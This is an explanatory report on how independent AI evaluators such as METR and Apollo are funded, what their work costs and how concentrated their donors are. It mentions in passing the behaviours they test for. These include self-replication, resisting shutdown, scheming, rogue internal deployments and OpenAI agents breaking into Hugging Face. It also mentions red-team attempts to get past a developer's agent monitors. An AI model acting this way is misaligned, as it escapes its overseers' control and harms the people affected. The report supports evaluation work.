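# How independent AI evaluation organisations are funded, and what happens if they close

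## What are independent AI evaluation organisations, and what does their work cost?

Independent AI evaluation organisations test AI models built by others and publish the results. They focus on models from the frontier developers, the few companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and some others) that build the most capable systems. Evaluators mostly look for dangers, such as whether a model could break into a computer network or keep itself running after its owners tried to switch it off. The organisations are small, and most are only a few years old. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that works out of a coworking space in Berkeley, California.

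### What an evaluation is

An evaluation usually tests what a model can do. In March 2024, TIME described METR's early method for testing whether a model could replicate itself by earning money, buying computing power and using it to run more copies. If researchers simply asked a chatbot to try and it failed, the reason might only be that they had asked badly. METR therefore looked for the prompts that produced the model's best performance, gave it software tools, and trained it further on parts of the task, such as searching a large number of files for relevant information. If the model still made no progress, METR could be fairly confident that it would also fail outside the test, and that a slightly stronger model would too. METR can be less confident of this as models improve and come closer to succeeding.

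Other tests measure what a model tends to do without being told to. Apollo Research, another evaluator, specialises in scheming, which its *About Apollo* defines as an AI system covertly pursuing misaligned objectives, meaning goals its makers did not intend.

In some evaluations, a developer writes a document arguing that the risks from its model are low, and an outsider checks the argument without running new tests. METR's *Updates* page lists five such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

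METR's largest project so far combined all of this. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, it got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies use them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the capabilities part alone drew on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), eight open-ended challenges, the companies' disclosures, and public evidence of how AI performs in real work. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation.

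Developers run tests like these themselves, but a company that wants to sell a model has an incentive to favour reassuring results. Secrecy is another reason to involve outsiders. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. An outsider can see the unpublished material and report a reasoned conclusion. Barnes, METR's founder, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that she does not want an arbitrarily large gap between what developers have internally and what anyone else has meaningfully overseen.

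An evaluator may not be able to close all of that gap for the public. METR's researchers saw internal data and interviewed staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment to a fair extent.

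### Where the organisations came from

Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. She started alone. Her project, ARC Evals, was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit. In September 2023, ARC Evals announced that it would leave ARC, and in December 2023 it became METR, a separate nonprofit. A nonprofit has no owners to receive profits, so all its income must go towards its stated purpose.

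Evaluation organisations commonly start inside an older charity. The formal version of this arrangement is called fiscal sponsorship. An established charity, the fiscal sponsor, holds the project's money and provides its legal status until it becomes its own legal entity. This lets the project take donations and hire people before it has a board or a bank account.

Apollo Research was also founded in 2023. It presented at the first AI Safety Summit in Britain that year, and in 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release. Apollo is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter obliges it to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

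METR is a nonprofit and Apollo is a for-profit company, though they do similar work. Other for-profit evaluators include EquiStamp, which builds and runs evaluations, and the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic recently took on as an evaluator. Governments also have their own evaluation bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute, which partners with METR, tests models as part of the state, so it doesn't have to look for donors or customers.

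METR and Apollo are still close to what funders call early-stage organisations, in their first years and with no endowment (invested money that yields an income) or steady revenue.

### What the money goes on

An evaluator's budget may include restricted funds, which are gifts that a donor has tied to one purpose. An evaluator cannot spend a grant for a new cybersecurity test on rent, so it may look well funded and still be short of money for other expenses. METR's *Why donate?* page emphasises that gifts through its online donation platform are unrestricted. Evaluators may also receive in-kind support, which is goods or services instead of cash. This is mostly free use of the developers' models, so a large expense does not appear in their budgets.

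Staff pay is the biggest visible cost. In March 2026, METR advertised a research post at $285,548 to $503,116 a year (METR, 2026). In May 2024, it had offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. The job titles differ, so the comparison is loose, but the bottom of the range rose by more than half. METR lists 25 technical staff on its website. If they were all paid within the 2026 range, their base pay would total about $7 million to $12.6 million a year, excluding pensions, insurance, the operations team and the cost of experiments.

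Those salaries are extraordinary for a nonprofit, but METR has to pay them to compete for staff, because most people who can test a frontier model could also build one. METR promises on its *Careers* page that base salaries are "competitive with top AI labs", and they do seem to be. Finance.ua's *Какие зарплаты получают ІТ-специалисты, работающие в Anthropic* reports Business Insider's analysis of American visa filings for 2026, which show salaries from $133,952 to $1.38 million for Anthropic's technical staff. METR's range falls well inside that.

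Nonprofits are at a disadvantage in hiring because they have no shares to offer. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received stock worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation covered in *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*, by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. That is about three times the highest salary METR advertises, and it comes on top of salary. However, an average like this can hide many employees who received much less, and shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash. Anthropic's conditions for independence also include that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. If that rule applies to individual staff, a researcher who leaves a developer to evaluate it may have to give up existing shares as well as forgo new ones.

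Barnes told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers and that the constraint was talent, not money, as Business Standard reported. METR was more positive in its own progress report for March to June, where it thanked candidates for their strong interest and mentioned hires from top PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. Both accounts could be true if the work is growing faster than the team. But when competing offers include a million dollars or more in stock, the shortage of willing researchers is partly a shortage of money, and no donor is likely to make up the difference.

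#### Paying humans to take the test

A less obvious expense is paying people to take the same tests as the models. METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, depends on their results. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that nobody has a single test that is easy enough for a weak old model and hard enough for a strong new one, so METR pooled tasks of very different sizes and graded each by how long a human expert needs for it. Evaluators call these human results baselines. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

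Baselines get more expensive as models get better. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for successive models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR has elsewhere assumed a rate of $150 an hour for human expert work. METR may pay its test-takers a different rate, but combining these figures gives a rough idea of how quickly the cost rises. The last column below multiplies each estimate by the hourly rate to give the cost of one expert making one attempt at one task.

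| Model | Time horizon, from Lee | One human attempt at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds | $1.25 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | $10 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes | $100 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours | $450 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | $1,800 |

Even the bottom row understates the problem. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, so the tasks must run longer than its horizon. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and its estimated 12-hour horizon had an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Paying one expert to attempt a 66-hour task would cost $9,900. A test needs dozens of tasks, preferably with several experts attempting each. Fifty 12-hour tasks with three experts each would cost $270,000, and enough experts might not be available.

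Spending less on having people attempt the tasks makes the results less credible. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complains that the whole chart rests on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's own peers, but a larger and more varied sample would cost more. The alternative is to estimate difficulty without having anyone do the task. METR did this for a study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It interviewed two leading contributors and separately asked an AI model to judge how much work each past improvement had taken. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each one-percent gain in speed, which is encouraging, though METR called the number very uncertain. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest capability study as of November 2026, covers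 difficulty estimation and baselining in a joint appendix.

#### Computing, and what a free token is worth

Developers meter the use of their models in tokens, which are fragments of text a few characters long. An agent that works on a problem for hours, writing code and running experiments, uses far more tokens than a chatbot conversation, and its experiments need separate computers. In the speedrun study, METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each per run, so running each model once could cost $60,000. Some of this spending yielded only null results, because careful checking showed that the apparent gains from two of the models were random noise.

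A New York Times profile from April 2026, republished in The Indian Express as *How do you measure an AI boom?*, reports that the major AI companies give METR free computing credits, but no money, in exchange for help testing their models. METR calls the free tokens "significant" but doesn't give their dollar value in the article. Its work therefore costs more than its donations suggest, and if a developer withdrew its credits, METR would have to pay to keep using as many tokens.

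Free access can also be too limited. In July 2026, testers told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they often share one connection to an unreleased model with other testers and quickly hit its usage cap. Some get days with a model where they used to get weeks. Evaluators can't buy more time, because only the developer can grant it.

#### Secrets and security

Some tests need material that is expensive because it is dangerous. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has made public. To build it responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about these flaws, known as zero-days, on the market where hackers and governments trade them. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and rival bidders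 include the Russian and North Korean governments. A fairly small test with twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. One developer dismissed the concern, telling Canal that its model could search the open internet for new vulnerabilities instead. Canal was describing his own company's costs for one kind of cyber test, and most evaluations don't need this kind of material.

However, every evaluator with deep access needs security, because unreleased models and developers' private data are attractive targets for theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models earlier in the year, and had later methodically probed its public-facing systems. It believes that they reached nothing sensitive in either case. Protecting against further attacks requires engineers, whom evaluators must hire from the same expensive pool as everyone else.

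### How small is small?

METR had 20 employees in March 2024, about 30 in April 2026 and around 35 that summer. It examines several developers at once. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees, more than a hundred times as many as METR.

The work is also slow, and money only partly helps. One METR staff member spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the assessment of Anthropic's research speed drew on about 11 weeks of internal data. In October 2026 Anthropic took in six METR employees as embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to that of its own staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic supplies their hardware and office space, which is again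 in-kind support. At METR's advertised rates, their combined base pay would be between $1.7 million and $3 million a year.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomed it, but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and that six people reading everything a developer produces would spend most of their time just keeping up. His objection is hard to answer with existing staff. Placing six people at each of the four developers in the Frontier Risk Report would take 24, and METR's website lists only 25 technical staff.

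## Who pays for independent AI evaluation today?

Donors pay for most independent AI evaluation. The best-known evaluators are nonprofits funded by foundations and wealthy individuals. A smaller number are companies that sell their work to customers or have raised money from investors. Governments fund a small share. AI developers let evaluators use their models for free, and some also offer payment, which not all evaluators accept. When Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would take in outside evaluators, it acknowledged that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" (CNBC, 2026).

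### Foundations and pooled funds

A foundation is a charity that gives money away, usually from one family's fortune or from an endowment. Its staff look for promising organisations or read applications, then recommend grants of a fixed size. When a grant runs out, the organisation has to ask for another.

Some foundations will fund an evaluator that has not produced anything yet, which few customers would do. Apollo Research got some of its first money this way. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025) recommended a grant of $1,535,480 for Apollo's startup costs, according to its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023). It expected Apollo to study how to tell whether AI models are safe, and especially whether they are deceptive. It also recommended $2,178,700 for Apollo's general support, for a total of about $3.7 million.

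General support grants are unrestricted, but other grants are tied to a single project. Open Philanthropy recommended $660,000 for MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, to support the projects of one group of trainees in winter 2024–2025. An evaluator funded only by project grants would need a new one for every project and would still have to pay its staff between grants.

Donors can also give through a pooled fund, in which a body that none of them controls alone distributes their combined money. METR has received money from two such funds, one at Longview Philanthropy and one at the German organisation Effektiv Spenden. It also credits the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends where donors should give. With arrangements like these, donors don't have to judge the quality of AI agent tests themselves. An evaluator can receive money from many donors through one successful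 application, but one refusal can also shut it out from all of them.

### METR's income since 2024

METR's finances are easier to follow than most. It announces its largest funding, and American nonprofits of its size have to file a public tax return, Form 990, every year.

METR describes the Audacious Project as its first funder on an institutional scale. TED, the nonprofit best known for its talks, brings this group of large donors together to support a new set of projects each year. Its members include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott. In October 2024, METR announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* that the group had raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and RAND, a nonprofit research institution. About $17 million was for METR, which leaves about $21 million for RAND, which mainly tests whether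 people could misuse AI systems.

Most of the group's other choices that year had nothing to do with AI. They included the Great Barrier Reef Foundation and a team of Argentine forensic anthropologists, so METR had reached donors well outside the small circle that usually pays for AI safety. The money was earmarked for developing ways to assess how well AI systems can act on their own and for helping companies and governments run the tests. Most of METR's work already fit that purpose, so the restriction probably did not constrain it much.

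According to its 2024 tax return, summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, METR received $13.6 million in contributions, which made up 99.7% of its revenue. The rest was $36,120 of investment income, and METR earned nothing from selling services. It spent $8.2 million, about half of it on pay. That figure understates the cost of its work, because several staff members, including Barnes, received part of their pay from a related organisation.

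METR finished 2024 with $5.4 million in net assets (what it owned minus what it owed). Its surplus for the year was the same amount, which suggests that it started 2024 with no net assets of its own. That would fit an organisation that had only just left its parent charity. At its 2024 rate of spending, $5.4 million would last just under eight months without new income, but METR might have had less time than that if donors had restricted some of the money to particular projects.

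The return also shows why announcements are a poor guide to income. METR announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project in October 2024 but recorded only $13.6 million in contributions from all donors that year, so more than $3 million of the Audacious money must have fallen outside the 2024 accounts.

In its progress report for September to November 2025, METR said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026: assessing the risk that the whole industry might lose control of its AI systems, measuring what AI agents can do, and studying how well automated monitors catch misbehaviour. The total, about $15 million, was nearly twice what METR had spent in 2024. METR was asking donors for this money and had no guarantee of getting it.

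In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, almost five times what it had asked for the previous November. It plans to use the money for its existing work and for newer projects, such as investigating AI incidents and tracking whether AI systems are speeding up their own development. METR raised this money before evaluators became a national news story. Its report on how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face came out later in August, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators.

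#### Why $71 million in commitments is not $71 million

A commitment is a promise to give money. Donors often pay large gifts in yearly instalments, and may make the later ones conditional on progress. A donor can also run into financial trouble before paying. METR cannot pay a researcher in 2026 with an instalment due in 2028, although the promise may make it confident enough to hire that researcher.

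METR gathered promises of $71 million in six months, but how much it will receive each year depends on how many years they cover. If donors paid the money evenly over two years, METR would get about $35.5 million a year. Over five years, it would get $14.2 million a year, barely more than the $13.6 million it recorded in contributions in 2024. CNBC describes the $71 million as "up from" the 2024 figure, which compares promises that may cover several years with contributions from a single year. METR has become much richer, but these two figures don't show that its annual income has grown fivefold.

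Donations had already started to change METR's staffing before the August announcement. In its report for March to June 2026, METR partly credited donors for its recent hiring, which included making some of its best infrastructure contractors full-time employees. Permanent employees are harder to let go than contractors if money runs short, so METR has taken on greater obligations to its staff as donors have pledged it more money.

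#### Who METR's donors are

METR publishes the names of many of its supporters:

| Kind of payer | Names on METR's list |
|---|---|
| Group of large donors | The Audacious Project |
| Foundations | Sijbrandij Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Packard Foundation, LaCentra-Sumerlin Foundation, Astralis Foundation, Expa.org |
| Pooled funds and recommenders | Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
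| Individuals | People from the trading firm Jane Street, David Farhi, Geoff Ralston, Dylan Field, Steve Newman |
| Government | Britain's AI Security Institute |

The list is varied, but it gives no amounts. A foundation that covers a fifth of METR's budget would be listed the same way as a person who once gave a small sum, so an outsider cannot tell which donors METR depends on. The donors may also have more in common than is apparent from the list. The Argentine news site Infobae reports that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into research on AI risks.

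### Individual donors

Individual donors can decide to give without a committee or an application form, which makes them useful when an evaluator needs money quickly. They can also stop just as quickly, so an evaluator can't count on receiving the same gift again the next year.

METR tells prospective donors that smaller gifts usually reach it through its donation platform, every.org, which collects them and passes them on in batches. The platform charges METR nothing, though transaction fees come out of each donation. Because these gifts are unrestricted, small donors have no say over which model METR tests or what it publishes, whereas large donors can negotiate their own terms.

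METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This rules out many people who understand its work and have the money to support it.

### Governments

Governments can make grants, as foundations do, or they can buy a particular piece of work. METR lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its supporters. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, has contracted METR to help it work out how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. METR describes the contract as "a small part" of its income, but the sum is unknown. METR's 2024 tax return shows no income from services, so the payments probably began later.

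A government contract gives the payer more control than most gifts do, because the agency decides what work it pays for. An evaluator can plan around a contract while it lasts, but cannot easily use the money to follow up a surprising result in another area. METR says that independent funding has been crucial to pursuing its most promising research, and an evaluator that depended on government contracts would have less freedom to choose its research.

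### Payments from developers

The companies that most need evaluations are also by far the richest potential payers. OpenAI offers to compensate every outside organisation that assesses its models. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it offers cash, free or subsidised use of its models, or both. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results and some assessors decline it.

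METR is one of the evaluation organisations that accept no money from AI companies. Other organisations, including Irregular and SecureBio, have also tested OpenAI's models. Irregular assessed GPT-5, and OpenAI used SecureBio's test of virology knowledge on the same model. It is unknown whether either organisation was paid for this work.

OpenAI's contracts help explain why these prices are not public. The excerpts it has published require the evaluator, called the "Supplier", to keep the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator that signed such a contract could not simply announce its fee. It would also need OpenAI's written approval before publishing research based on the work. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, so some of these prices may eventually become public.

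Anthropic has been more open about who pays, though not about how much. It is bringing in staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models act in line with human values. Anthropic wrote on its blog that it would pay for this directly because the work was important and urgent, but that it thought the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term, CNBC reports. METR and other nonprofits planned to use their own money, which comes from charitable donors, to try out parts of the same arrangement.

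Donors have at least once paid for work that a developer needed. When OpenAI wanted an outside account of the Hugging Face attack, METR supplied two employees and a contractor and accepted no payment. OpenAI is worth vastly more than METR, and OpenAI's agents had caused the problem. This was a strange subsidy for METR's donors to provide, but it also bought them a report that nobody could dismiss as the work of a paid consultant.

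#### How long the work lasts

Developers also tend to offer short engagements. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a nonprofit, will check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

Apollo Research plans to have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). At the salaries METR advertises, those two person-years of work would cost between about $570,000 and $1 million in base pay, a large fraction of Apollo's 2023 startup grant. Apollo may pay its staff differently, and it is unknown whether OpenAI is covering any of the cost.

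Transluce's project with OpenAI lasts only six weeks. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* notes that the two organisations intend to follow it with about eight more weeks in early 2027, but that intention gives Transluce little basis for hiring. Even if OpenAI pays generously for these projects, an evaluator needs other funding to cover salaries before and after them.

The label "independent assessment" also covers quite different services. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The work may be very useful, but a developer has more commercial reason to buy it than to buy an assessment whose main purpose is to tell the public about the developer's failures.

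Pressure on developers to find evaluators has grown faster than agreement on who should pay them. In late September 2026, executives from six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". How to fund such evaluators remained unresolved. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC.

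### Free access and other help in kind

Free model use is the one kind of support that even evaluators with strict rules about money tend to accept. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits for using models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes this policy and quotes Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, as saying that the institute took no compensation for its audit of Google DeepMind.

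OpenAI lists credits as a form of compensation, while METR does not count its free tokens as funding. Both descriptions are defensible, because tokens are worth money but cannot be used to pay salaries. A developer that provides tokens therefore has less leverage over an evaluator than one that pays the evaluator's staff.

The developer alone decides how much support to give and for how long. That support is often useful only for studying the developer's own products, since credits for OpenAI's models can't be used on Anthropic's. An evaluator that wants to compare companies needs separate support from each of them or enough cash to do without it. Under recent agreements, OpenAI is also supplying Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power for their tests, which makes the work possible but doesn't add to either organisation's cash.

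### Investors

A for-profit evaluator can raise money by selling shares. Investors buy them if they expect the company to be worth more later, and they do not expect annual reports on how much it has improved safety. The company can usually spend the money on whatever helps it grow, but it does have to grow, because investors profit when it sells more, attracts new investors at a higher price, or is acquired.

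Vals AI builds benchmarks that measure how well AI models perform tasks in particular industries. Many businesses could use the results to choose which model to buy. Vals announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, and its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year.

It is less obvious who would buy an assessment of whether AI agents could run without permission inside Anthropic. It would benefit the public, most of whom will never be customers of an evaluation company. Investors' enthusiasm for Vals is therefore weak evidence that they would support the kind of work METR does, and the whole $40 million should not be counted as safety funding.

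Apollo began with philanthropic grants, has since raised a seed round (a young company's first substantial investment), and now promotes a product called Watcher on its website. The share of its income that comes from sales is unknown.

Andrew Freedman told CNBC that he foresees an "influx of capital" of this kind. He runs Fathom, a policy nonprofit that wants governments to license private evaluators. He may be right, but his organisation is working to bring about the future he predicts.

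### How eight other organisations compare

The table below gives the latest known sum for each organisation, though some sums are several years old or cover only part of the organisation's work. It leaves out METR and free model use.

| Organisation | Legal form | Main payers | Latest known sum | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Open Philanthropy at first; investors since | $1,535,480 for startup costs, plus $2,178,700 for general support | June 2023; second grant undated |
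| AVERI | Nonprofit | Unknown, but no cash from frontier developers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| RAND (its part of Canary only) | Nonprofit | The Audacious Project | About $21 million | October 2024 |
| Vals AI | For-profit company | Investors | $40 million | August 2026 |
| EquiStamp | For-profit company | Customers | Unknown | Unknown |
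| Accenture (its work at Anthropic only) | For-profit company | Anthropic | Unknown | Announced September 2026 |

Many entries in the table are "unknown", which makes these organisations' finances hard to compare. The nonprofits have to publish accounts eventually, but this takes time. In October 2026, METR's most recent tax return was for 2024. If other nonprofits file at a similar pace, the public may not see how much each of them received in 2026 until late 2027 or later. Private companies like EquiStamp may never publish comparable figures.

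An organisation's legal form is still a fairly good guide to who funds it. METR relies on gifts, as does RAND's part of Canary. AVERI, Redwood and Transluce have no shareholders, so they need gifts, grants or paid work. EquiStamp relies on income from customers. Investors fund Vals while it builds a business, and Apollo has moved from donors towards investors.

Accenture differs from the other evaluators because evaluation is a tiny part of its business. If Anthropic ended its contract, Accenture would lose one client among thousands, whereas a specialist evaluator of 30 people that lost its main payer might have to close. Accenture therefore has a financial security that METR can't get through fundraising, but it also has less reason to keep doing the work if nobody pays for it.

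The known funding for 2026 is very unevenly spread. METR's commitments and Vals's funding round total about $111 million, and no other organisation discussed here has a known sum for the year. Some of this unevenness must come from what gets announced. Organisations are more likely to publicise $40 million than $400,000, so there is surely more money in the field than the table shows. But the missing sums would have to be very large to close the gap, since METR's commitments alone are 19 times as large as Apollo's two early grants combined.

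An evaluator's funding is also a poor measure of how much others rely on it. Redwood Research, which studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. In October 2026, METR published the results of another joint project, which needed one employee from each organisation. The two spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. METR had announced $71 million in commitments two months earlier, while Redwood's income for the year is unknown.

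## Why do so many evaluators depend on a few funders?

When METR publishes a report, anyone can read it for free. Economists call this a public good because one person's use leaves as much for everybody else, and people who don't pay still benefit. A bank that uses AI models gets the same warning from METR whether or not it donates, so it has little financial reason to donate.

Nonprofits in other fields have the same problem. *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research* (Chikoto, Ling and Neely, 2016) cites earlier work by Fischer and colleagues, who found that the more public a nonprofit's services are, the more likely it is to rely on donations. Nonprofits that mainly benefit particular people can charge those people. An evaluator could sell its reports only to subscribers, but then it would no longer be warning the public.

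### Why the natural customers are a problem

Developers have the most direct use for an evaluation, so they are the natural customers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluations typically happen when a frontier developer opts in or commissions and pays for them. The developer controls the terms either way. The paper also cites economist Steven Shavell's 1983 argument that a company engaged in a risky activity knows more about the risk than anyone else but may still spend too little on understanding or reducing it. Developers may therefore buy less testing than the public would want, even though they can easily afford it.

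Businesses that use AI models could also pay for evaluations, and they far outnumber developers. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that these businesses rarely have the information from developers that a thorough evaluation needs. A hospital could pay someone to test how a chatbot answers its patients' questions, but it can't pay for access to OpenAI's unreleased models.

Evaluators also turn down some money to protect their independence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that society needs trustworthy risk assessments, and that these benefit when assessors have no commercial or contractual ties to developers. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR said it was open to donations from developers' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. It has since ruled out all such donations.

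That leaves donors without ties to developers, and small donations cover little of an evaluator's costs. A gift of $70,000 would pay about a quarter of the lowest salary in METR's 2026 advertisement for a researcher. An evaluator with dozens of researchers on such salaries needs at least a few donors who can give millions.

### Few foundations, and fewer separate decisions

Few foundations give large sums to AI safety. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the risks of rapid AI progress when Coefficient began funding the field over a decade ago. There are more now, but Coefficient is still much bigger than the rest. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who want to give or receive grants, listed eleven funders in August 2026. It estimated that Coefficient gave $400 million to AI safety in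 2025, about 72% of the list's total. Only three others gave more than $10 million: Longview Philanthropy ($60 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($35 million) and Macroscopic ($30 million).

Coefficient's share may be falling. The Bulletin expects it to drop to about 56% in 2026, with Coefficient giving $1 billion and other funders also giving much more than before. Many of these numbers are the compiler's best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders on the list give to each other. The $1 billion looks especially uncertain. Coefficient Giving wrote in March 2026 that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because it would rather prepare for growth in 2027 and 2028. If it gave $400 million again and every other funder met the Bulletin's expectations, its share would be about 34%.

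However, $250 million of the money expected in 2026 comes from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. An evaluator that avoids developers' money would probably have to turn it down. Without that money, Coefficient's expected share is about 65%. All these figures are for AI safety in general, and Coefficient's share of evaluation funding alone could be higher or lower.

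Most of Coefficient's money comes from one foundation, Good Ventures, which Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including a little over $200 million from other donors. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wrote that Good Ventures had almost never rejected a grant that Open Philanthropy referred to it. If that is right, a recommendation from Open Philanthropy's staff almost always led to a grant in the past.

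The smaller funders have some ties to Coefficient and to each other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, a technology investor. Lightcone Commons, announced in 2026, gets its initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, and chooses grants with the same process as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longview mostly advises other philanthropists on where to give. An evaluator could apply to several of these funders and have some of the same people involved in the decisions.

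Applying to more funders only helps an evaluator much if the funders judge separately. Suppose that five foundations would each fund 30% of the evaluators that apply. If they decide independently, an evaluator that applies to all five has an 83% chance of getting at least one grant. If all five follow the same adviser, the chance is 30% however many of them it applies to. Real funders are somewhere between these two cases, but outsiders can't tell exactly where because funders seldom publish their refusals.

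Funders have good reasons to rely on each other's judgement. Few people can assess a proposal to test AI agents, and Coefficient says some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year at big AI companies. By the Bulletin's count, Coefficient has about 70 of the roughly 110 staff who work on AI safety at the listed funders, while several of the others have only one or two. A funder with one employee can't investigate every evaluator itself, so it would be sensible to ask someone who has.

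One large grant can also discourage other donors, an effect that researchers call crowding out. When METR made its earlier appeal, a commenter praised its work but doubted that it was the right choice for individual donors in the effective altruism movement, because the Audacious Project's award suggested that METR could raise money elsewhere. That reasoning is sensible, but if many donors follow it, an organisation with one big funder will find it harder to attract small ones.

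### Two measures of concentration

The simplest measure of funder concentration is the largest funder's share of an organisation's income. It gives the fraction that would disappear if that funder left, but it leaves out how the rest of the money is divided. The other measure, the sum of squared shares, includes every funder. To calculate it, divide each funder's contribution by the total, square each of these shares, and add up the squares:

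H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first funder's share, s₂ the second's, and so on for all n funders. H is 1 if there is one funder and 1/n if n funders give equal amounts, so it is 0.1 for ten equal funders.

Both measures are useful because evaluators with the same largest funder's share can face different risks. Suppose two evaluators each get half their income from one foundation. The first gets the other half from a second foundation, so its H is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The second gets the other half from fifty donors who each give 1% of its income, so its H is 0.25 + 50 × 0.0001 = 0.255. The first evaluator is in more danger because losing either foundation would halve its income. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same H, which is 2 for the first evaluator and almost 4 for the second.

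H is usually called the Hirschman–Herfindahl index, after two economists who independently proposed it for measuring concentration in trade and industry. Tuckman and Chang introduced it to research on nonprofits in 1991. It can also measure how concentrated funding is across a whole field. Based on the Bulletin's estimates, H for AI safety philanthropy is about 0.54 for 2025 and 0.37 for 2026, equivalent to 1.8 and 2.7 funders of equal size.

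### Epoch AI's donors

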